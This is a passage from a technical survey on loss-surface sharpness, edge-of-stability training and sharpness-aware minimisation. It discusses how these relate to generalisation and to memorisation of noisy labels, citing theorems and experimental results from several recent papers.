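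P²(w₁²m² + w₂²(1 + a²)) ≥ 2c · P²m√(1 + a²)

because u² + v² is never less than 2uv. The right-hand side depends only on the product of the two weights, so rescaling the layers cannot lower it. Call the factor P²m√(1 + a²) g(t), using whichever side of the bend gives the smaller value.

At a perfect fit, the Hessian is the average over examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias contributes 1 to that squared length, so adding up all the units gives

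λ ≥ 1 + 2 Σ c g(t)

For the 101 alternating labels, the sum is about 73 and the sharpness is at least about 150, so plain gradient descent can keep this fit only at a learning rate below about 0.013. With 201 labels, the sharpness is at least about 590 and the limit falls to about 0.0034.

The factor g depends heavily on where a bend is. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at t = 0.9, where a unit can be active on only 5% of the examples. A bend at t = 0.9 therefore gets about 800 times less weight than one at the centre.

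### The guarantee for one input

Qiao and colleagues credit the result for perfect fits to Mulayoff and co-authors, and extend it to networks that leave some training error. Their inequality is

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

Here L is the training loss and x_max is the size of the largest input, taken as at least 1. For a ReLU network, the integral is the sum of the slope changes, each multiplied by g. The inequality holds for any number of hidden units, at any point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and no bend falls exactly on a training input. If the labels contain random errors of fixed size, the inequality rules out a perfect fit unless η is of order 1/n² or smaller.

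Limiting how much a network can bend also limits overfitting, because it leaves a set of functions small enough that, with plenty of data, none of them does much better on the training set than on new data. For labels and outputs of bounded size, Qiao and colleagues proved an upper bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data lowers the bound by about 60%. The test labels in this result are as noisy as the training labels, so a small gap means the network has not fitted the noise.

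A second result is that if the network's training loss is no higher than the true function's, its mean squared error against the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5). In general, no method can achieve a faster rate for functions with a limited total change in slope, and kernel methods cannot do better than n^(−2/3).

Both guarantees hold only on an interval inside the range of the data, where g is not close to zero. For evenly spread inputs, this interval can be the middle two thirds. Near the edges, the network may still fit individual noisy points.

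Doubling the learning rate η lowers the gap bound by at most 13% and the error bound by at most 24%, because they fall no faster than η^(−1/5) and η^(−2/5). Too high a rate is harmful because the fitted function can no longer bend enough to follow the true one. In simulations by Qiao and colleagues, the error first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. Their theorems apply to any sufficiently flat network, however it was trained, but do not prove that gradient descent finds one with low training loss.

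### More input dimensions weaken the guarantee

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended the analysis to inputs with d coordinates, spread evenly through a ball. The generalisation gap of flat solutions still goes to zero as the training set grows, but the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also proved that in the worst case the gap cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For solutions that keep the weights small, as weight decay does, the rate is about n^(−1/4) in any dimension. These rates give the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the gap:

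| Coordinates d | Flat solutions, growth that is enough | Flat solutions, growth needed in the worst case | Small-weight solutions, growth that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 47 million | 16 |

The cause is that large weights can add very little sharpness near the edge of the data. In d dimensions, a ReLU unit bends along a plane. If the plane lies at distance t from the centre of a ball of radius 1, the factor g is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this expression equals 0.001 when d = 1 and 10⁻¹² when d = 10, so a unit that is active only beyond such a plane can have very large weights and add almost nothing to the sharpness. The outer region also holds more of the examples in higher dimensions. If inputs are evenly spread, 10% lie farther than 0.9 from the centre in one dimension, compared with 65% in ten. The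 number of separate caps that planes can cut from the ball also grows exponentially with d, so a network can use a different unit for each small group of examples.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments and call it neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten coordinates each, using a linear true function and label noise with variance 1. At η = 0.9, the sharpness hovered around the threshold of 2.2, and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, so the network had essentially reproduced the noise. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of about 0.08, and a run with η = 0.01 and weight decay reached 0.055. Because the two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, comparing them can't separate the two effects,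 but the first run shows that a network at the edge of stability can memorise noisy labels.

### Data that a flat network can take apart

Real images have thousands of coordinates, but they do not fill a ball evenly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked how the arrangement of the inputs changes the guarantee. The worst case is a sphere. For any distinct inputs on a sphere of radius 1, and any labels between −D and D, they constructed a network with at most n hidden units that fits every label and has a sharpness of at most

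1 + (D² + 2)/n

A plane can cut off any single point of a finite set on a sphere, so each example can have its own unit that is active on that example alone. The unit has an output weight of +1 or −1, and its input weights are scaled so that its signal equals the size of the label y. The squared gradient with respect to the unit's parameters is then y² + 2, so after averaging over n examples it adds at most (y² + 2)/n to the sharpness. The output bias adds at most 1. With 100 labels of ±1 the sharpness is at most 1.03, so gradient descent could stay at this network at any learning rate up to about 1.9. This is impossible on a line, because a unit that is active on an inner point is also active on every point on one side of it.

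The protection returns when the data are low-dimensional. If the inputs lie on a limited number of flat pieces of dimension m, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples, and the rate no longer depends on the number of coordinates. For data on lines, halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues trained the same network on noisy labels with two sets of inputs in 50 dimensions. The error against the true function was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere, about equal to the noise variance of 1, and 0.07 for inputs on a union of 20 lines.

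Images are probably somewhere in between. With 30,000 examples and the same true function, the network quickly fitted noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs but resisted overfitting on MNIST digits for tens of thousands of steps. By this account, heavy pixel noise should make images easier to memorise at a given sharpness, because independent noise in every pixel moves them away from any low-dimensional structure.

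### Confident classifiers can be flat and wrong

The results so far use squared error, whose curvature does not shrink as the fit improves. Classifiers usually train with logistic or cross-entropy loss, whose curvature vanishes as the network becomes confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that flatness then no longer prevents a network from fitting wrong labels, even with only one input variable.

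They take n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give each a label of +1 or −1 in any pattern. For every confidence level γ there is a network whose output is γ at each positive example and −γ at each negative one, so it fits every label, and whose sharpness is at most of order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The factor n² comes from the bends, as with squared error, but the exponential eventually outweighs it. For n = 100, leaving out the unknown constant, the bound is:

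| Confidence γ | (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 340 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

At γ = 30, no practical learning rate would make this network unstable, even if every label were random. Dinh and colleagues objected that sharp networks can generalise well, which they showed by rescaling the layers. Qiao and Wang's construction shows that flat networks can generalise badly.

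Qiao and Wang also found a case in which flatness does help. Call a training example uncertain if the network's output on it lies between −γ and γ. Let ρ be the share of uncertain examples and p the probability that the network assigns to a label at confidence γ. They proved that

1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| h(x) dx ≤ (λ + 2x_max L)/(ρ p(1 − p))

where h is the same kind of factor as g, calculated from the uncertain examples alone. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain examples, a flat network therefore cannot bend much. The bound loosens quickly as γ grows, because p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−γ).

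This inequality also limits how a network could reach the flat memorising solutions. If 100 labels alternate between +1 and −1 and the network fits them all at confidence 1, its sharpness is at least about 280. At confidence 5 it is at least about 47, so plain gradient descent could not settle there at a learning rate above about 0.04. Very flat memorising networks exist only at higher confidence, and a run that raised its confidence on all examples together would have to pass through the sharp region to reach them. This may explain why Qiao and Wang's runs did not end in such solutions. They drew noisy labels whose probability of being positive varied between 27% and 73%, and trained a network with 400 hidden units on up to 400 examples. With a constant learning rate, gradient descent did not converge to the memorising networks, especially with many examples. Rates of 0.8 or 1 gave smoother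 functions than a rate of 0.01.

The final guarantee needs an extra assumption, because a network that is confident everywhere has no uncertain examples. Qiao and Wang assume that the network's loss on new labels approaches that of the true function as n grows, however slowly. This holds, for example, if training fits the data at least as well as the true function does and the size of the weights grows sufficiently slowly relative to n. The network must then be uncertain in nearly the same places as the true probabilities. Inside that region, flatness improves the rate to n^(−2/5), the best possible for functions with a limited total change in slope.

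Random label flips widen the region where this guarantee applies. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem flip at random, the correct probability for the true label of a clear example is 90%. This corresponds to a confidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, so every clear example counts as uncertain at γ = 2.5. With clean labels, the correct confidence can be much higher, and the bound then gives little information.

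### The edge of stability can speed up the fitting of wrong labels

A limit on sharpness might still slow the fitting of wrong labels during training, even if it does not prevent it. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this with full-batch gradient descent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and trucks, 50 of which they deliberately mislabelled. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, they continued the run as two copies. One kept η at 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved η, which doubled the threshold and kept this copy below the edge of stability until its sharpness reached the new threshold.

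When training is measured as steps multiplied by η, the copy that stayed at the edge reduced its loss faster on the mislabelled images and on images that Kwag and colleagues had artificially pushed away from the other class. The other copy improved faster on typical images and images near the class boundary. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, only the mislabelled images gained from staying at the edge.

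Their explanation is that the edge of stability favours groups of examples whose gradients point along the direction of greatest curvature and stay large. Under cross-entropy, an image's gradient shrinks once the network classifies it well, but an image with a wrong label keeps a large gradient until the network has fitted it. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, and the experiments measured the speed of fitting rather than the accuracy lost on clean test images. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that the stability limit hinders the fitting of wrong labels in particular.

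### The flattest solutions can be lookup tables

A model can memorise its training data even when it is the flattest of all the solutions that fit the data perfectly. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian rather than by its largest eigenvalue. Its test problem has no wrong labels. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

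When a network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. Wen and colleagues show that, in a network with one hidden layer and bias terms, this squared length is at least 2|y|√(‖x‖² + 1) for an input x with label y. With d = 30, the trace of any perfect fit is therefore at least 4√31, or about 22.3. At least two networks reach this minimum. One has four active units, which detect the combinations of the first two coordinates, and classifies every input correctly. The other has one unit for each training example and outputs zero on all other inputs, so with 100 training examples it is right on fewer than one in ten million of the possible inputs.

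The lower bound depends on the size of each label, not its sign. Flipping some labels from +1 to −1 therefore leaves the minimum trace unchanged, and the lookup table still reaches it with the wrong labels. On this problem, the trace of the flattest fit can't be used to tell whether the labels are right.

Small changes to the network affect whether flat solutions generalise. If the hidden units have no bias terms, they cannot isolate single examples, and Wen and colleagues proved that every flattest fit generalises once n is somewhat larger than d. They also trained networks on 100 examples with d = 30 using SAM, an optimiser that seeks flatter regions. With bias terms, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden signals for each example, some of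 the flattest solutions are still lookup tables. SAM nevertheless reached a solution that generalised almost perfectly, so something other than flatness must have led it there.

### Large learning rates and models that remove noise

The argument about bending applies most closely in practice to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their training method, denoising score matching, adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ to a training example x and trains the network to point from the noisy value back towards x. The model can memorise its training data even without wrong labels. For a finite training set and small σ, the best possible denoiser sends every noisy value back to its nearest training example, so a generator that uses it produces copies of the training data.

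This ideal denoiser is very irregular. With two training examples at 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, its output goes from −44 at 0.45 to +44 at 0.55, and the jump becomes larger and steeper as σ shrinks. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, proved for one-dimensional data and one hidden layer that SGD cannot settle arbitrarily close to it when σ is small enough and

η > 4096σ²/(μn²Δ)

where Δ is the smallest distance between two training examples and μ is the factor by which the method shrinks the data before adding noise. Halving σ lowers the required learning rate fourfold. The fresh noise also makes the proof easier, because averaging over it smooths out the corners of the ReLU units and gives the loss a second derivative everywhere.

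The theorem guarantees only a tiny excess loss. The guarantee depends on a cap on the network's output weights, and if the cap is high enough for the network to approximate the ideal denoiser, the guaranteed excess loss shrinks as σ²⁰. The experiments show a clearer effect. With ten training examples in the plane, a model trained at η = 0.05 generated points close to the training examples, while one trained at η = 2 generated points spread more like the true distribution. The second model was limited to a nearly linear denoiser, so it had roughly learned a single Gaussian fitted to the training data, which suits data that really are Gaussian. Wu, Marion and colleagues do not claim that larger learning rates improve generated data in general.

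Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, looked for the effect in image generators trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Larger rates delayed copying, with training time measured as steps multiplied by η, and gave better images before copying began. After that, the learning rate had little influence. The theorem concerns the solution where training finally settles, so it does not explain a benefit that appears earlier. Marion and Wu also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the threshold 2/η does not apply directly. They attribute the rarity of copying in large models mainly to early stopping, since the number of steps before copying begins grows in proportion to training set size.

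## Measured sharpness and the generalisation gap on corrupted data

The theorems on flat solutions cover small networks and simplified data. For larger networks, researchers have mostly trained many models and compared the sharpness of each one's minimum with its accuracy on new data. The two can be correlated even if flatness doesn't help. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) offers a stronger test because it deliberately lowers sharpness and can do so without changing the data or the learning rate.

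### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with the Adam optimiser until the loss stopped improving. Two were fully connected, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for speech (TIMIT). The other four were a shallow and a deep convolutional network for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, each time from a random starting point.

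The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian took too much computation, so they measured a worst-case rise in the loss. They let each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1), searched this region for the highest loss, and expressed the increase as a percentage of one plus the original loss. With ε = 0.001, the averages were:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 10% of data | Worst-case rise, batch 256 | Worst-case rise, batch 10% of data |
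|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy every time, although training accuracy was always above 98%. However, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST the worst-case rise in loss grew 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network it grew ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried data augmentation and adversarial training, which recovered some of the accuracy lost with large batches, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

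Keskar and colleagues argued that mini-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp valleys, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. Later work pointed to a simpler cause, the small number of updates that large batches give. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 5,000 gives 10 updates per epoch, against about 195 with a batch of 256. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), one group traced the accuracy loss to this difference and removed it completely by adapting the number of updates. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that Keskar and colleagues also saw small batches carry the weights farther from their starting point. The survey also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images that lost no accuracy, because the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size after a warm-up. Part of the apparent effect of batch size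 may therefore have come from a learning rate that was too low for the batch.

### Rank correlations across 2,916 networks

Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022) ran a much larger comparison in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, training 2,916 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds for each of 972 combinations of seven settings. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, or about 99% training accuracy, and discarded runs that never reached this loss. Stopping at the same loss keeps differences in the networks' confidence from distorting the comparison. Before measuring sharpness, they rescaled each network so that its filters had weights of similar size, which reduces the problem raised by Dinh and colleagues.

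They compared ten measures, nine of them based on the loss around the solution. The most successful was the average loss after adding random noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight. They compared each measure with the generalisation gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs where the sharper network also has the larger gap, minus the share where it does not. A correlation of 0.867 therefore means that about 93% of pairs agree.

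| Setting varied | Values | Largest eigenvalue | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.867 |
| Batch size | 32, 128, 512 | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| Momentum | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.882 | 0.990 |
| Network width | 32, 48, 64 | 0.070 | −0.762 |
| Skip connections | with, without | −0.148 | 0.655 |
| Batch normalisation | with, without | −0.089 | −0.085 |
| All settings together | | 0.415 | 0.606 |

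When only the learning rate changed, networks with a lower averaged loss nearly always had smaller generalisation gaps. Higher learning rates correlated with both a smaller gap (−0.793) and a lower averaged loss (−0.934). These runs cover only a twofold range of learning rates, so they do not show what happens at 0.1 or 1. The supplement gives a starting rate of 0.1 for these runs, which conflicts with the listed values.

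The result for width was the opposite. Wider networks had smaller gaps but a higher averaged loss, so in about 88% of pairs the sharper network had the smaller gap. Bisla and colleagues suggest that a network with more capacity can outperform a smaller one even from a sharper minimum. The measure may also contribute to this result, because adding noise of a fixed size to every weight disturbs a network more in total when it has more weights.

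### Runs with flipped labels and noisy pixels

Bisla and colleagues then corrupted the training data. In one set of runs, they changed each CIFAR-10 label to one of the nine wrong classes with a probability between 0 and 1. In another, they kept the labels and added Gaussian noise to every pixel, with standard deviations from 0 to 4. They trained ResNet-18 five times at each of ten levels of label noise and twenty levels of pixel noise. Among the ten measures, averaged loss had the second-highest rank correlation with the generalisation gap, and they describe it as robust to both kinds of noise.

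These runs can't show the effect of the learning rate, because it was the same in all of them, starting at 0.1 and falling tenfold at epochs 150 and 200. They also can't show that sharpness causes the gap, because the noise level can affect both. As the share of wrong labels rises, networks still fit them but do worse on clean test images, so the gap widens. If fitting wrong labels also requires more curvature, sharpness rises too. The number of steps needed to fit the data also grows with the noise level, so it would correlate with the gap without causing it.

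The geometric argument for flat minima concerns different points on one loss surface, but changing the labels changes the surface. Comparing networks at a fixed noise level avoids this problem. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared only networks with the same architecture and training set for a similar reason.

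### Sharpness can follow the learning rate without predicting accuracy

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, the data augmentation and the use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Their main measure of sharpness was the largest rise in loss when each weight can shift only in proportion to its own size, so rescaling the layers does not change the measure. They computed it with and without normalising the scale of the network's outputs.

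Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 in one version of the measure and −0.36 in the other. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups. Without normalisation, their correlation was −0.68, meaning the flatter of two transformers had the higher test error in about 84% of pairs. On test images with blur, noise and other common distortions, the relationship was even less clear.

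Higher learning rates went with lower sharpness in both kinds of network, especially among runs with the same augmentation and mixup. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects training settings such as the learning rate better than it reflects generalisation, and that whether lower sharpness goes with better generalisation depends on the setup.

Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a very large dataset, that were fine-tuned on ImageNet, higher learning rates went with lower sharpness but more errors on unusual test images such as sketches. Large steps change more of the pretrained features, and the original features cope better with unfamiliar images. The researchers who compared these models also examined 56 transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, and found that the correlation between sharpness and test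 error was close to zero or negative.

They also object to how earlier studies chose their settings. Learning rate, batch size and momentum all control the noise in SGD, so varying each of them is largely the same experiment. The noise scale η/(B(1 − β)), where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and β the momentum, varies 320-fold across the settings of Bisla and colleagues, and the learning rate accounts for only a factor of two. Sharpness and accuracy would still correlate if more noise lowered one and improved the other through separate mechanisms.

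Diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient βᵢ of a linear model is the product of two weights, show why no single sharpness measure can work for all data. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and the worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. For the solutions (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the average-case sharpness is 3 and 6 respectively, so the sparse solution is flatter by that measure. The worst-case sharpness is 3 and 1.5, which makes the dense solution flatter. The average-case measure is the better guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter equally.

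### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the mini-batch gradient g at the current weights θ and move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to θ and apply it there: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ + ρg/‖g‖).

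The toy valley L = ½S(z)x² shows how SAM favours flat regions. Near the valley floor, the uphill direction points almost straight across the valley, so SAM's first step increases the distance from the floor from x to about x + ρ. The update then changes z, the position along the valley, by about −½ηS′(z)(x + ρ)², compared with −½ηS′(z)x² in plain gradient descent. At x = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the push towards flatter regions is 36 times as strong. SAM gets this push from ρ at any learning rate, whereas gradient descent gets a strong push only if its steps are large enough to keep x large.

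Every SAM update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer*, found that moving only about half of the weights in step 1 preserved or improved accuracy. To compensate for SAM's extra computation, Foret and colleagues let SGD train for twice as many epochs and reported the better SGD result.

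On clean data, SAM reduced the test error of a wide residual network from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. In a separate CIFAR-10 run, it lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training from about 24 to 1.0. A related optimiser from Bisla and colleagues, which minimises their averaged loss, gave a test error of 30.0% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, compared with 36.2% for SAM and 38.3% for SGD with momentum. These results support the view that seeking flatness can improve accuracy on clean data, though changing the gradient may also have other effects.

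### Large gains on wrong labels, small gains on distorted images

Foret and colleagues also trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after flipping a share of the training labels at random. Accuracy on the clean test set was:

| Labels flipped | SGD | SGD with mixup | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% |

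With 40% of labels flipped, SAM made about four fifths fewer test errors than SGD and performed comparably to methods designed for noisy labels. Mixup, which does not target the curvature of the loss, achieved most of the same improvement.

Distorted images gave a different picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise:

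| Noise level | SGD | SAM | Test errors removed by SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.69% | 97.19% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% | 13% |
| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% | 4% |

SAM was more accurate than SGD at every noise level, but by less than one percentage point. From no noise to the strongest noise, SGD's accuracy fell by 17.2 points and SAM's by 16.8, so SAM did little to reduce the effect of the noise. A likely reason is that strong pixel noise removes information that no optimiser can recover, while wrong labels leave the images intact and do harm mainly when the network memorises them.

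Chen and colleagues also prove that SAM can help with noisy inputs. In their model, one patch of each input carries a signal that depends on the class, the other patches contain random noise, and a small share of the training labels is wrong. A two-layer convolutional network trained by SGD fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Its test error is still close to the best possible if the signal is strong enough, but the required strength grows as the fourth root of d, the number of coordinates in a patch. Below a similar threshold, its test error is at least 10 percentage points above the best possible. With SAM, the required strength does not grow with d, apart from logarithmic factors.

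They attribute the difference to early training, when SAM keeps the network from learning the noise patches. Their proof does not use the Hessian, because a ReLU network's loss is not smooth enough for that. The theorem therefore explains a benefit of SAM without showing that flatness causes it.

### The advantage peaks midway through training

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, found that SAM's advantage over SGD is largest well before the end of training. If the advantage came from ending in a flatter minimum, it should be clearest at the end. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, using a learning rate of 0.01 for both SGD and SAM. Test accuracy peaked partway through training, at 69.5% for SAM and 52.5% for SGD, and then fell. During the early epochs, it closely followed the difference between how well the model fitted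 the correct labels and how well it fitted the wrong ones. SAM fitted more of the correct labels before it began to fit the wrong ones.

They studied a version called 1-SAM, which takes a separate uphill step for each example. For a linear classifier, they derived exactly what this does. Let z be the classifier's output on an example, with positive values meaning agreement with the given label. In plain gradient descent with logistic loss, the example pulls on the weights with force 1/(1 + eᶻ). The uphill step lowers z by C = ρ‖x‖, so SAM multiplies the force by

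(1 + eᶻ)/(1 + eᶻ⁻ᶜ)

This factor increases with z, so the examples the classifier already fits well gain the most. With C = 1, the pull of a correctly labelled example at z = 3 grows by a factor of 2.5, from 0.047 to 0.119. The pull of a mislabelled example at z = −3 grows by only 3%, from 0.953 to 0.982. The mislabelled example therefore goes from pulling 20 times as hard as the correct one to about 8 times as hard, so the correct examples continue to guide training for longer.

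It would be natural to assume that SAM works the same way in deep networks. Baek and colleagues tested this by splitting each example's gradient into two factors. One is the force just described, which depends on how well the network fits the example. The other is the Jacobian, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which gives the direction of the update. They then applied SAM's uphill step to only one factor at a time:

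| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM on the force only | 54.13% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| Full 1-SAM | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8% |

Removing the explicit reweighting from the deep network made almost no difference, and nearly all the gain came from the Jacobian. For a two-layer linear network, they showed that the change to the Jacobian acts approximately like a penalty on the hidden layer's activations and the last layer's weights. Adding such a penalty to SGD in the deep network recovered about half of the gain.

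Baek and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may have similar results. Small weights and activations keep the outputs small, so the loss on correctly labelled images doesn't vanish once the network classifies them correctly. The gradients from these images stay large, and the loss on mislabelled images cannot become as high. This indirect effect is a hypothesis, whereas the results in the table come from direct interventions. With clean labels, the penalty improved on SGD by only about 1 point, while SAM improved on it by 8, so the penalty does not account for everything SAM does.

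These findings show that the sharpness of the final minimum is a poor explanation for the gain on noisy labels. Curvature may still play a role during training, since the Jacobian also appears in the Hessian. Wen and colleagues also give an example in which SAM found a flatter solution that generalised worse.

### Later explanations

Baek and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain how 1-SAM slows the learning of wrong labels, because 1-SAM strengthens the force of mislabelled examples too, though by less. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, considered two images of the same class, one labelled correctly and the other wrongly, that share a feature. The two images pull the weight attached to that feature in opposite directions. If the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 12% for both images, the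 correctly labelled one pulls with force 0.12 and the mislabelled one with force 0.88, so the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.76. With C = 1, SAM raises the forces to 0.27 and 0.95, but the net pull falls to 0.68, so the weight moves more slowly towards the wrong label.

Their proof covers linear models, so they tested the idea in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong. In 35% to 45% of the weights, SAM's gradient had the same sign as SGD's but was smaller. In these weights, the gradient increasingly pointed in the direction favoured by the mislabelled images. When Luong and colleagues used SGD's gradient for just those weights, the network fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under full SAM. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images hardly changed.

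Their modified optimiser, SANER, halves SAM's gradient in those weights. With half the labels wrong, it raised test accuracy from SAM's 88.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100. Both optimisers reached about 96% on clean CIFAR-10 data, so the wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for SAM and 5.5 points for SANER.

Luong and colleagues also found a much smaller advantage for SAM over SGD than the earlier experiments did. On CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% of the labels wrong, SAM beat SGD by only 1.8 to 2.8 points across four architectures, while Baek and colleagues found a gap of 17 points on CIFAR-10. Both groups reported the best test accuracy during each run, which removes the damage from late memorisation, but their training recipes differed. Luong and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.1, reduced it twice and augmented the images, whereas Baek and colleagues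 kept the rate at 0.01 and did not use augmentation. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the smaller advantage comes from the higher learning rate.

Xu and Pang (2026) argue in *NCSAM* that wrong labels also interfere with SAM. The uphill step follows the gradient of the whole mini-batch, which includes the mislabelled examples. If the correct examples contribute a gradient of (1, 0) and the mislabelled ones (−0.5, 1), the sum is (0.5, 1), and the step points 63 degrees away from the direction the correct examples would give. Xu and Pang propose simulating label errors during training and using them to correct the step. The standard update always rescales the step to length ρ, so label noise can change only its direction, contrary to their claim that it can also make the step too long or too short.

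Their objection applies to versions of SAM that take one uphill step for a whole mini-batch. 1-SAM takes a separate uphill step for each example, so a mislabelled example changes only its own step. Baek and colleagues found that the gains on noisy labels were largest with 1-SAM.

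## Learning rate and the memorisation of wrong labels

SAM slows the fitting of wrong labels, but even with plain gradient descent, networks in most image experiments learn to recognise the classes before they memorise wrong labels. The learning rate affects when memorisation starts, but results conflict on the direction. Some experiments found that a high rate delays memorisation, and others that the rate should be lower when labels are noisy.

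### Why correct labels usually win first

According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks first learn simple patterns in the correctly labelled data and only later fit the contradictory patterns that wrong labels create. Many methods for noisy labels rely on a consequence of this, the small-loss hypothesis, which holds that an example whose loss stays small is probably labelled correctly.

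Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it had memorised the wrong labels.

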